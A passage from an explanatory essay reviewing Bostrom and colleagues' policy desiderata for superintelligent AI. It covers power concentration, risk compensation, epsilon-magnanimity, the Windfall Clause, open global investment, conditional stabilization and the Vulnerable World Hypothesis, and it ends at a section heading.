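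The blogger Scott Alexander argued, in the discussion under the LessWrong essay *On owning galaxies*, that it would be hard for one person inside a company to take such an advantage. The chief executive would have to replace the safety staff with people both loyal and extremely competent, then have them alter every important model over several months without anyone blowing the whistle, all before the government began watching closely. The company would also need a lead so large that no rival or state could respond. Another commenter replied that a company as a whole might turn its AI to its own ends at everyone else's expense, without any plot against colleagues. Alexander's obstacles are real, but most of them would hinder a chief executive acting against the company and would do little to protect people outside it.

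### Some people make lucky bets

Radical technological change ruins some fortunes and makes others, and Bostrom and colleagues think a machine intelligence revolution could amplify this effect. It is the main source they list of "permutation", meaning change in who holds wealth and power. Investors normally protect themselves by diversifying, but a footnote explains why that might not work. Some assets, such as stakes in secretive start-ups, are not for sale to most people. A country that depends on one industry cannot quickly move into another. Prices may rise so fast that most of the gain is gone by the time a new kind of asset looks promising. Even if the richest person were perfectly diversified, someone who bet everything on one successful firm could overtake them. The balance of military power could also shift, and military strength is harder to diversify than wealth.

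Trammell and Patel give evidence that a stake in AI companies is hard to buy. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and much of the new AI wealth has arisen in companies that ordinary savers cannot invest in. However, they expect less turnover among the wealthy later. New fortunes have gone to founders as well as existing investors, but once machines can found companies, the machines' owners will collect the proceeds. Bostrom and colleagues had already made part of this argument, observing that capital is easier to bequeath than talent and that very long lives would let owners keep it themselves. Fortunes will likely shift sharply for a time and then hardly move, so a good deal could depend on who happens to be ahead when the shifts end.

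### A regime stops needing supporters

The last of the four is automated security and surveillance. The previous section covered how this helps rulers coerce people, but Bostrom and colleagues also stress its effect on the distribution of wealth. They cite *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that rulers share their spoils with the people whose support keeps them in office. A ruler who depends on a few generals enriches them, while one who depends on millions of voters builds roads and schools. If machines provide the ruler's security, the ruler needs fewer supporters and can keep more of national output.

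The four dynamics can work against each other. When machines replace workers, the people who legally own the machines benefit, but their ownership is worth something only while courts and police enforce it. A first mover with a decisive advantage, or a regime with an automated army, could take the machines from them. Different people might therefore hold wealth and power for a while, and those with the weapons would be in the stronger position.

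*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* includes the criticism that the paper's points about allocation would apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial and agricultural ones. This is fair for churn and the shift from wages to profits, but much less fair for automated security, because steam power did not remove the need for soldiers and policemen. The philosopher John Symons (2025) writes in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the volume in which the paper appeared, that it arguably depends on unrealistically optimistic predictions about the arrival of superintelligence. But he finds it useful as a "philosophical fable", much as the state of nature was for early modern political thinkers, since ordinary economic growth also changes what rich countries owe to poor ones. If both critics are right, much of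 the paper's argument would hold even if superintelligence never came.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will win

The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what place they would have in it. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people are partly in this position with superintelligence, because nobody is sure who will build it, where or when. Most people value a second million less than the first, so they would do well to accept a kind of insurance, in which whoever builds superintelligence shares the gains with everyone else.

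The paper extends this from wealth to power. It suggests that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so preferring certainty means that each extra life under one's control is worth less than the one before. This gives everyone a reason to want power to be widely distributed, at least to the extent that individuals keep control over their own lives.

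A simple formula, which is not in the paper, shows where the argument applies. Let the value of controlling n lives be √n. Certain control of one life is then worth 1, while a 10% chance of controlling ten lives is worth 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, so the safe option is much better. But if an actor puts its own chance of winning at p, the gamble is worth p × √10, which exceeds 1 once p is above about 32%. A front-runner that confident should refuse the insurance that ordinary people should want.

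A larger prize makes this worse. With square-root values, an actor should gamble for control of n lives whenever its chance of success exceeds 1/√n. For eight billion lives that is about one in 89,000, so nearly any serious AI company would take the bet. This conclusion depends heavily on the formula. If total power could never be worth more than twice as much as control over one's own life, no prize would justify a gamble with less than a 50% chance of success. Bostrom and colleagues say that typical individuals have fairly rapidly diminishing returns to power, but not how rapidly, or whether the people who run AI companies and governments are typical.

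Alexander and a critic disagreed about this under *On owning galaxies*. Alexander thought only an extraordinary megalomaniac would risk prison for absolute power when the alternative was being a trillionaire. The critic thought being a trillionaire was nothing compared with absolute power. Nobody can settle this with data, but the insurance argument is far weaker if even a few people in a position to seize absolute power want it as much as the critic expects.

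States, by contrast, already have a lot to lose. Under the same formula, an actor that is sure of keeping a fraction s of all power does better by gambling for the rest only if its chance of winning exceeds √s. That threshold would be 50% for a great power with a secure 25% of all power, but only 10% for a start-up with a secure 1%. Established states therefore have more reason than a well-placed newcomer to agree to share, provided they believe their present share is secure and do not expect a rival to take everything.

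Overconfidence also makes actors less likely to agree to share. Suppose ten actors could agree to take a tenth each, but four of them each believe they have a 35% chance of winning everything. Those four would refuse, even though their estimates add up to 140% and so cannot all be right.

Uncertainty about who will win also shrinks as the leaders pull ahead, so people would have to make the bargain early and then find a way to hold the eventual winner to it. Growiec and colleagues observe that a handful of companies already dominate the market for frontier AI because training costs so much. Most of the world's population can now be fairly sure that they will not build superintelligence. They have the strongest reason to want the insurance but very little to offer in return.

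A guaranteed minimum of power might be easier to agree on than a full division. Bostrom and colleagues point to human rights treaties as evidence that countries already accept one. They acknowledge that China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and that the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes building a similar preference into AI systems by giving them an objective with a strong aversion to inequality of power among people. It concedes that the degree of aversion may seem extreme and defends it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

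### A share for everyone exposed to the risk

Another argument for sharing the benefits rests on fairness and applies regardless of anyone's bargaining power. Bostrom and colleagues describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If superintelligence could destroy humanity, its developers are endangering her without asking her, so fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefit if things go well. This argument is the basis for their desideratum of universal benefit, which holds that everyone who is alive at the transition or could be harmed by it should get some share.

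Bostrom and colleagues propose a general Risk Compensation Principle. Courts usually make people pay for harm after it has happened, but they cannot compensate victims who are dead or collect damages that the culprit cannot afford. In such cases, under the principle, policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself. The owner of a factory with a one in a thousand chance of killing its neighbours would owe something to all of them, even in years when nothing goes wrong. Bostrom and colleagues warn against applying this too eagerly, because innovators also create benefits for strangers that they are never paid for. If innovators had to pay for every risk without credit for those benefits, they would attempt too little.

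The principle leaves the size of the share vague. The argument is for a commensurate portion, but the final desideratum requires only "some share", which a small payment would satisfy. It also doesn't require sharing power, so a dictator who paid every person on Earth a generous income would meet it in full. The principle differs from epsilon-magnanimity, a separate desideratum about generosity that costs the very powerful little, because people have a claim based on the danger they were exposed to, however generous the winner is.

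Delivering the share would be difficult too. Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI does all the essential work, only policies aimed at capital will reduce inequality for long, such as giving everyone a stake in capital or taxing it to fund a basic income. Such policies might work in a country where the machines' owners live. But in a country behind the technological frontier, they point out, income that goes to foreign owners is as lost to the local population as income kept by an autonomous AI. Trammell and Patel add that poor countries have been catching up by putting underused workers to better use, which would stop helping once machines could do the work. They see a steeply progressive global tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous. People in poor countries would therefore depend on foreign governments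 agreeing to such a tax.

Bostrom later gave a reason to think that people like the girl might gain even from a dangerous transition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. This reasoning applies to the girl only if she shares in the benefits. If the winners kept the medicine to themselves, she would have borne the risk and received nothing. Universal benefit is therefore more important to Bostrom's later argument than it was to the original paper.

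### Does continuity protect the rich?

Continuity is the desideratum that deals most directly with concentration. Under it, the path to superintelligence should preserve enough order and institutional stability for people to make bargains, such as social safety nets, behind the veil of ignorance, before they know who will gain or lose. The path should also keep concentration and permutation (changes in who holds wealth and power) from being "unnecessarily large". Bostrom and colleagues address this desideratum to anyone who dislikes such shifts, on principle or because they expect to lose by them.

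Limiting permutation means keeping a reasonable degree of continuity in the distribution of wealth and power, and the original desideratum also includes avoiding greater concentration. An obvious objection is that this would keep today's rich at the top, but that is an easy misunderstanding. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, written by an admiring reader, summarises the desideratum as a call for policies that sustain the existing distribution, which is stronger than the original wording.

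Bostrom and colleagues answer in a footnote that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons want less inequality, and do not want a few of the poor to change places with the rich. In the example of four people, changing 40, 30, 20 and 10 to 10, 20, 30 and 40 leaves inequality the same, while changing them to 28, 26, 24 and 22 reduces it a lot and keeps everyone's rank. Continuity therefore allows a large amount of redistribution.

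This answers only part of the objection. According to the same footnote, the poor would gain on average from a permutation in which everyone draws somebody else's position from an urn. The person with 10 units would expect 25. That person has a good selfish reason to prefer the urn, and the paper counts selfish reasons elsewhere, when it appeals to people who simply expect to lose. It also aims to be fairly neutral among the private interests of "influential actors", a group that excludes most of the poor. Continuity also includes no test of legitimacy. A dictator's hold on power is an existing distribution too, and the desideratum does not distinguish a coup that overthrows a democracy from a revolution that creates one.

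*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) has since proposed something close to continuity in practice. Companies would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, while people, funds and governments worldwide bought their shares and states promised not to seize them. Bostrom has described this model as "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo approximates. Bostrom's case for it rests on a comparison with nationalisation. If the United States nationalised the project and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of humanity would own all of it, for a global Gini coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a lower coefficient, 0.90 to 0.92, for worldwide share ownership.

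Wide shareholding is slightly less unequal on this measure than the alternative, which is very unequal. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would probably have even less under other realistic arrangements. A project run by an idealised United Nations would include more people, but Bostrom doubts that today's powers would agree to it or that it could work fast enough. Under wide shareholding, elites in rival states could buy shares in the leading company and might then feel less need to race it or sabotage it.

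*Open global investment comparisons and critique* records an objection from the LessWrong writer Wei Dai that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk to everyone else. This nearly reverses the Risk Compensation Principle, because the people imposing the risk would get the largest payments. Bostrom replied that nobody taxes people for increasing existential risk now, that punishing them afterwards for following existing incentives could be a mistake, and that the model is compatible with higher taxes as long as they come nowhere near 100%. The 2018 paper proposed compensating the people at risk, which does not require punishing anyone. A substantial tax spent on everyone would satisfy the principle and be consistent with Bostrom's reply.

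All of this assumes that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. *On owning galaxies* argues that they would not, because they have always depended on force and a superintelligence would have more force than anyone. It argues that even a benevolent superintelligence would have no reason to preserve whatever "arbitrary distribution of wealth" existed when it arrived. Alexander defended the survival of property as one of several possibilities. AI systems might keep following their published rules, including rules about obeying the law, while the people in charge had a stake in the existing order and little time to replace it. Property would then survive through inertia, without anyone having agreed to it. Shareholders would keep their shares, and the girl in Azerbaijan would get whatever her government had secured for her beforehand.

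## Guaranteeing a minimum of generosity from the very powerful

The girl in Azerbaijan has a claim to some of the benefits because the developers of superintelligence put her at risk. Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for sharing that does not depend on anybody's claims, which is that in a rich enough world it would take almost none of the available resources. They call the resulting desideratum epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small positive number. It is met when at least a tiny share of vast resources goes to values that take few resources to satisfy and that few people oppose except because of the resources required. These could include a basic income for everyone, community projects, works of art and help for wild animals.

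### Why the first 0.1% matters most

Bostrom and colleagues start from what they call cornucopia, the possibility that superintelligence multiplies the world's wealth many times over. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that cheap machines of merely human-level intelligence could raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years. Food, medicine and housing have diminishing returns, so a small fraction of such an economy could supply nearly as much of them as anyone could use.

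Foreign aid is one of their examples. If a poor state gives away 0.1% of its output, the sum is too small to make much difference. If an extremely rich state gives 0.1%, everyone in the world might have an excellent life, and raising the gift to 10% might add little, so almost all the benefit comes from the first 0.1%.

Suppose that under one policy the rich state is equally likely to give 10% or nothing, while another policy guarantees 0.1%. The first produces fifty times as much aid on average. But if 0.1% is enough for everyone to live well, the second is far better, because the first carries a 50% chance of mass poverty. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the priority today may be to encourage more altruism, whereas in a cornucopia it would be to minimise the chance that there is none at all.

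Their calculation for a basic income shows how much growth this would take. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost $304 trillion. For that to be 5% of world output, output must be about $6 quadrillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries, so the economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, which is about six doublings. Over the past century output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take two centuries. Hanson thinks machines could shorten the doubling time to a year or even a month.

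Five per cent is not tiny, however. Paying for the same income with 0.1% of output would require an economy of $304 quadrillion, about 3,750 times the size of the 2017 economy. An economy that had grown only tenfold would need to spend more than a third of its output, and people would argue about that share much as they argue about redistribution now. The claim that generosity is nearly free therefore depends on extraordinary growth.

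It also depends on values that a finite amount of resources can satisfy. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good will consider 10% a hundred times as good as 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues restrict the desideratum to "resource-satiable" values, so this is more a limit on its scope than an error.

### Three grounds and two routes

Bostrom and colleagues offer three grounds for wanting such a future. First, many people today have modest wishes, such as saving a dying language, that go unmet only because money is short, and they would prefer a future that granted those wishes. Second, there is moral uncertainty. Bostrom has proposed handling it with an imaginary "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true. Delegates with 2% of the seats would win few votes on proposals that needed a lot of resources, but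 the other delegates would have little reason to refuse them something that needed almost none. Third, powerful people may want to be generous, or at least, in the paper's words, "to not be a complete jerk".

The first ground gives ordinary people a reason to push for the arrangement in advance. The other two could motivate whoever ends up in charge, but only if they have moral doubts or a conscience.

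A footnote describes two routes to an epsilon-magnanimous future. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or at least one extremely powerful actor could be personally magnanimous. The first is much safer. Suppose each powerful actor has a 70% chance of being willing to pay for everyone's basic needs, and any one of them could afford it alone. The chance that at least one pays rises from 70% with a single actor to 1 − 0.3¹⁰, or more than 99.999%, with ten who decide independently. Real elites share attitudes, so the true figure would be lower, and one hostile actor with enough weapons could stop the others from paying. Even so, concentrating power makes the minimum less reliable while increasing the need for it.

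In his 2025 paper on open global investment, Bostrom applies the argument to space. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1%, every living human could have 10 solar systems. The arithmetic is about right, since one galaxy of 100 billion stars split among 8 billion people is about 12 stars each. Scott Alexander reasons similarly, half in jest, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander thinks the worst case under a future oligarchy is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. This is reassuring only if Amodei is among the oligarchs and keeps his pledge.

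### A comfortable population with no power

Suppose the economy has reached $304 quadrillion and one man controls 99.9% of it. The remaining 0.1% gives each of 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year, so nobody is poor. The man also appoints every judge, owns every newspaper and commands every armed robot, and nobody can remove him. This arrangement could satisfy epsilon-magnanimity, which limits deprivation but not domination, and is compatible with robust totalitarianism. Bostrom and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper for a guaranteed minimum of power, but their desiderata on allocation don't include one. They include only the looser aim of avoiding unnecessary concentration, which appears under continuity.

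Nor could anybody make this man keep paying. The best reply is that he would have little reason to stop, because he would save only 0.1% of his wealth and might provoke unrest. That is a good answer to worries about greed but a poor one to worries about malice, since a ruler who mildly enjoyed humiliating people could also do so for a tiny share of his wealth. The payments might also end under a later ruler. If each new ruler had a 1% chance of ending them for good, they would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred successions.

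The condition about opposition excludes many of the values that most need protection. A free press costs little, but a dictator objects to it for other reasons, so extra wealth does not change his mind. The same is true of a religion he detests. The condition does have a reasonable defence. Bostrom and colleagues wanted desiderata that people with very different politics could accept, and a duty to support every value would include cruel and oppressive ones. Technology would not reconcile a dictator with his critics, but it may remove some other conflicts. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only a little about animals, and note that bioengineered meat could eventually satisfy both concerns.

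It is hard to give everyone status, because only one person can be the richest in town, however rich the town becomes. Bostrom (2025) acknowledges that many actors have "positional preferences that are not resource-satiable". But people mostly compare themselves with neighbours and colleagues, and a rich society can support any number of choirs, chess clubs and local competitions. These could satisfy much of the ordinary desire for esteem, though not the desire to outrank everybody.

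Political voice has a different problem. Ballots cost little to provide, but a ruler would oppose any vote that could remove him. A token share of the votes would not help, because someone with 0.1% always loses to someone with 99.9%. The most promising reply is to distinguish control over one's own life from control over collective decisions. Everyone can choose a job, a faith and a partner without taking that choice away from anyone else, so a minimum of personal freedom is possible for all, though it would last only as long as the ruler allowed.

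*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* raises a similar objection to a scenario in which people hold permanent property rights over cosmic resources. In that scenario, people can trade these claims for assets on Earth, so the wealthy end up in control of an underclass that is rich by today's standards. The essay rejects that outcome as intolerable and points out that the claims need not be tradable, just as democracies forbid citizens to sell their votes. A ban on trading would not, however, stop a ruler from confiscating the claims.

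### The Windfall Clause

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that firms might keep their profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above it with all of humanity. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Windfall clause* traces the idea to that book. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out how a company could make such a promise binding. All six authors belonged to GovAI, and two of them, Dafoe and Flynn, had written the policy paper with Bostrom.

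A company that adopted the Clause would agree to give away part of its profits if AI made it extraordinarily rich. O'Keefe and colleagues use annual pre-tax profits of 1% of world output as a rough threshold for a windfall. The obligation rises in bands, like an income tax, and they present these rates as an illustration, not a firm proposal:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in that band owed |
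|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Tying the bands to world output keeps the promise sensible if the whole economy grows. The 1% band is deliberately set below the windfall threshold, because small early payments would show that the company intended to keep its promise and would give the organisations distributing the money some practice. When the report appeared, Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above 0.1% of world output, and Apple's had been about 0.06% in 2018. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached 1%.

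In the main example, a company earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. Split evenly among 8 billion people, that is $61 each. If it all went to the poorest 800 million, they would get $610 each, which would matter a great deal to them but is far below $40,000. A single company would have to earn more than 16% of world output to fund the policy paper's basic income in a $6 quadrillion economy.

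The bands also apply to each company separately. One firm with profits of 10% of world output would owe about 1.8% of world output. Ten firms with profits of 1% each would together owe 0.09%, a twentieth as much on the same total profits. The illustrative Clause is therefore suited to a single dominant company and would collect little from a group of large rivals.

### Could a company sign it, and would it?

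The directors of an American company have a duty to act in its interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. Courts there generally defer to directors' business judgement but expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. They argue that a court should assess the promise by its expected cost at signing, much as it would assess share options, which may be worth little when granted and billions later.

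That cost could be low. Suppose a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. At a 10% annual discount rate, the present cost is about $65 billion if the windfall happens, so the expected cost is about $650 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars. In return, a company could hope for public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments would seize its assets.

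But the cost is low only because the windfall is distant and unlikely. By the same method, a company with an even chance of starting the payments at once would face a cost of about $2.4 trillion. Its directors would have far more reason to refuse and a much weaker legal defence if they signed. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that the offer would become less attractive as AI advanced, and called the project time-sensitive.

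The full Windfall Clause report also answers a long list of objections, including that governments should simply tax the profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues were open to taxation, but thought a few companies would be easier to persuade than political majorities, and that national taxes would mostly benefit the citizens of rich countries. The shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), suggests releasing companies from their obligations if the combined burden of tax and donations grew too heavy. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the Clause as a middle way to spread AI profits where taxes might fall short.

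O'Keefe and colleagues worried more about evasion. Careful drafting could stop a company from moving profits to a subsidiary, but a company earning 1% of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. The report suggests giving the distributors a stake in the company, or access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. Neither measure would help much against a company that no longer obeyed courts. The report concedes that the Clause would share profits while leaving control of advanced AI in private hands, and suggests non-voting shares to avoid certain legal problems.

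One historical precedent in the report shows that even a willing donor can fail to give money away. A mining company in the Belgian Congo made enormous profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

No AI company appears to have adopted the Clause. OpenAI came closest when it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent. The company dropped such caps in its 2025 restructuring.

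### From donations to shares

Later legal work made the Clause look harder to enforce. The 2020 report argued that American courts would treat the promise as binding even if the company got nothing in return. But *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that English courts might often be unable to order a company to keep its promise, which could make the agreement "practically unenforceable". A companion post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, calls the lack of satisfactory remedies a serious problem. Both were part of *Towards a Worldwide, Watertight Windfall Clause*, a study of several common-law countries that its author shelved in 2023 because of other research commitments.

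Others considered who should receive the money. The report's appendix had sketched a Windfall Trust, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has since described a project of that name to design a fund that would give everyone born on Earth a share. In the Foresight Institute talk *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova presented a plan to pay the poorest people first, so that the world's minimum income would rise steadily. At Oxford, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines redistribution with technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

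AI companies have since begun to make their own offers. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, reported in October that Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and that OpenAI was exploring ways to share profits. Shares can gain value at any level of success, whereas the Clause yields nothing until profits are huge. Ignoring tax and new share issues, a 5% claim on profits is worth more than the Clause until a company earns about 1.3% of world output, and less after that.

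Bostrom's open global investment model relies on people buying shares instead of receiving gifts. He accepts that in a cosmic bonanza even a tiny holding, or none, might be enough for anyone's material needs. But he argues that the bonanza might not happen, that people who are generous now might change after such an upheaval, and that a shareholding would reassure rival governments more than a promise of solar systems. He says he is not strongly convinced that the model is best and wants it available for comparison with others.

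Shares can also carry votes, so the model could spread some control as well as income. How much control it spreads depends on how the votes are allocated. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each, a second class has ten and a third has a thousand, and founders might hold some of the third class. If founders owned 1% of the company in third-class shares and the public owned the rest in ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that his numbers are only examples and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread.

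The model also includes protections for investors against the host government, which might be tempted to nationalise such a valuable company. The company could keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, and could let influential people in many countries invest, so that they would oppose a seizure. Bostrom also suggests a remote off-switch, with data centres running only while enough countries kept sending them coded approval. If at least four of nine countries had to approve, any six could shut the data centres down by withholding approval. Unlike a donation contract, the switch would give outsiders some physical means of enforcing their rights, as long as neither the company nor its host government could bypass it.

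## When the same authors saw concentrated power as a safeguard

Several of the Oxford texts that warn about extreme concentration of power also treat it as something humanity might one day need. A remote off-switch would let outsiders restrain the company that leads in AI, but danger could also come from large numbers of individuals. If any competent biology graduate could make a weapon that kills millions, for instance, somebody would have to be strong enough to stop them all.

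### Conditional stabilization

Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways a failure to cooperate could end in catastrophe. Superintelligence could help people invent a "doomsday device" that is then cheap and easy to build. Developers racing to be first could skimp on safety. Countries could drop protections, such as rules against mistreating digital workers, because businesses would avoid any country that kept them.

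They respond with the desideratum of conditional stabilization, which is that drastic stabilizing measures be taken in time if such a catastrophe would happen without them. They say this might require, for example, a feasible way to establish a singleton (a single world authority), a regime of intensive global surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge.

They also suggest milder preparations, such as using today's international problems as practice for harder ones. But they add that it could make sense to prefer paths to superintelligence "that empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage", which the actor could use to stabilize the world if necessary. Later in the paper, they describe the same kind of advantage as a cause of extreme concentration of power.

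The if-then form suits a paper written for people with different politics. A libertarian who thinks no such emergency will ever happen can accept the desideratum, because it calls for drastic measures only if the emergency is real. But the measures would have to be prepared in advance, so a world that could switch on total surveillance within days would already have the cameras in place.

The desideratum also doesn't specify who decides that the emergency is real or when the emergency powers should end. The German government suspended civil liberties in February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. Bostrom and colleagues want a good policy to satisfy all their desiderata to a high degree, including continuity. Continuity would not necessarily prevent such an outcome, because it rules out only unnecessary concentration of power, and governments with emergency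 powers usually claim to need them.

### Fast decisions and doubtful consent

Another desideratum is speed and decisiveness, the capacity to decide quickly and act globally. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be desirable to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements much faster than countries can negotiate and ratify a treaty. This also favours concentration, because fast decisions usually mean few deciders. Alternatively, they allow that AI development could be slowed until slower forms of decision-making can keep up. That would leave parliaments a role, although somebody would still need enough power to slow down every developer.

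Bostrom and colleagues also consider whether AI could undermine the norms that usually limit power. Their first example is consent. If a "super-persuader" could talk almost any unaided human into almost any deal, a signature would prove very little. They suggest counting consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI advisor or an AI guardian approved the deal.

Their second example is political participation, for which they give several justifications. Participation brings more information into decisions, makes decisions reflect more people's interests, may be valuable in itself, and helps people see decisions as legitimate. A superintelligence might know more than all the voters together and predict what they want without asking. The first two justifications would then fail, and people might come to see the wish to take part as "quaint and perverse" if their interventions only made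 things worse.

Bostrom and colleagues say they use these examples only to illustrate the general point that some norms may have to go, while others may need more protection than usual. But their account of participation omits the justification most relevant to tyranny, that voters can remove a government against its will. They name accountability as a principle that AI could undermine but do not discuss it. A machine that predicts everyone's preferences perfectly helps the public only as long as its controller wants it to.

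### Security against autonomy

In the research agenda, Dafoe found two overarching principles behind these desiderata, security and autonomy, and wrote that "they are in tension". Security includes AI safety and conditional stabilization, while autonomy includes freedom, continuity and sovereignty. Security might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with the ability to shut them down quickly. A world of several cooperating powers might achieve this, Dafoe wrote, "but it may require concentration of power and authority".

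He then asked for the "least infringing" arrangements that would stabilize the world. The question resembles a test that courts apply to restrictions on rights, when they ask whether a milder measure would have worked. The agenda does not answer it, but an earlier section on arms races describes four kinds of international body that could serve as steps:

1. An agency sets safety standards.
2. It also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violations.
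3. It has enough power of its own to enforce the rules.
4. It develops the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on it, like the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946.

Dafoe thought the first was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, and said the fourth would need especially careful design. Monitoring AI laboratories is also far less intrusive than monitoring everyone. On this reading, the least infringing arrangement is the lowest step that works.

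Dafoe also considered a route without an international body. He asked whether one or several leading developers or states could carry out a unilateral "stabilization" of the world (the quotation marks are his) without risking catastrophe. For the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon", he referred readers to the agenda's section on ideal governance. That section discusses shared values, constitutional safeguards and the benefits of cooperation, but it never mentions a hegemon again, and its advice is about good government in general rather than what would make such a power trustworthy.

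The unilateral route was tempting because cooperation looked hard. Dafoe listed six conditions that make agreements more likely, and thought AI did worse than other fields on four of them: agreement on what counts as compliance, easy verification, low risk from being cheated, and weak incentives to cheat. He took some comfort from relations between China and the West, which he described in 2018 as more cooperative than those in earlier arms races. He also asked whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. If they do, a dominant leader is good for safety. He left the question open, citing an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

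### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives the fullest argument for concentrated power as protection. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but nobody knew that until physicists worked it out.

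Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and people have very varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

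A black ball could make destruction too easy for individuals, as with the home-made bombs, or give states strong reasons to strike first. It could also make many small actions add up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom argues that secrecy, deterrence and control of materials would each help in only some of these cases. He concludes that a general solution needs extremely effective preventive policing within countries and strong global governance.

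The policing would have to be so good because there could be thousands of potential attackers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of 7.6 billion, that is at least 7,600 people, so a police force that stopped 99% of them would still let 76 destroy a city each.

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies the wearer's movements and surroundings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. For 7.6 billion people,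 the total is about $1.06 trillion, which is 0.8% of 2017 output adjusted for price differences between countries, but 1.3% at market exchange rates. On either measure, this is less than the world spends on its armed forces, so cost alone would not rule the system out.

Bostrom wants global governance partly because a single state could undermine any arrangement that depends on every state taking part. A country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, might fail to stop one of them from releasing a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it is otherwise well run. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower could in theory close the gap in global governance if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He does not say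 that this would be a good world.

### What Bostrom says about tyranny

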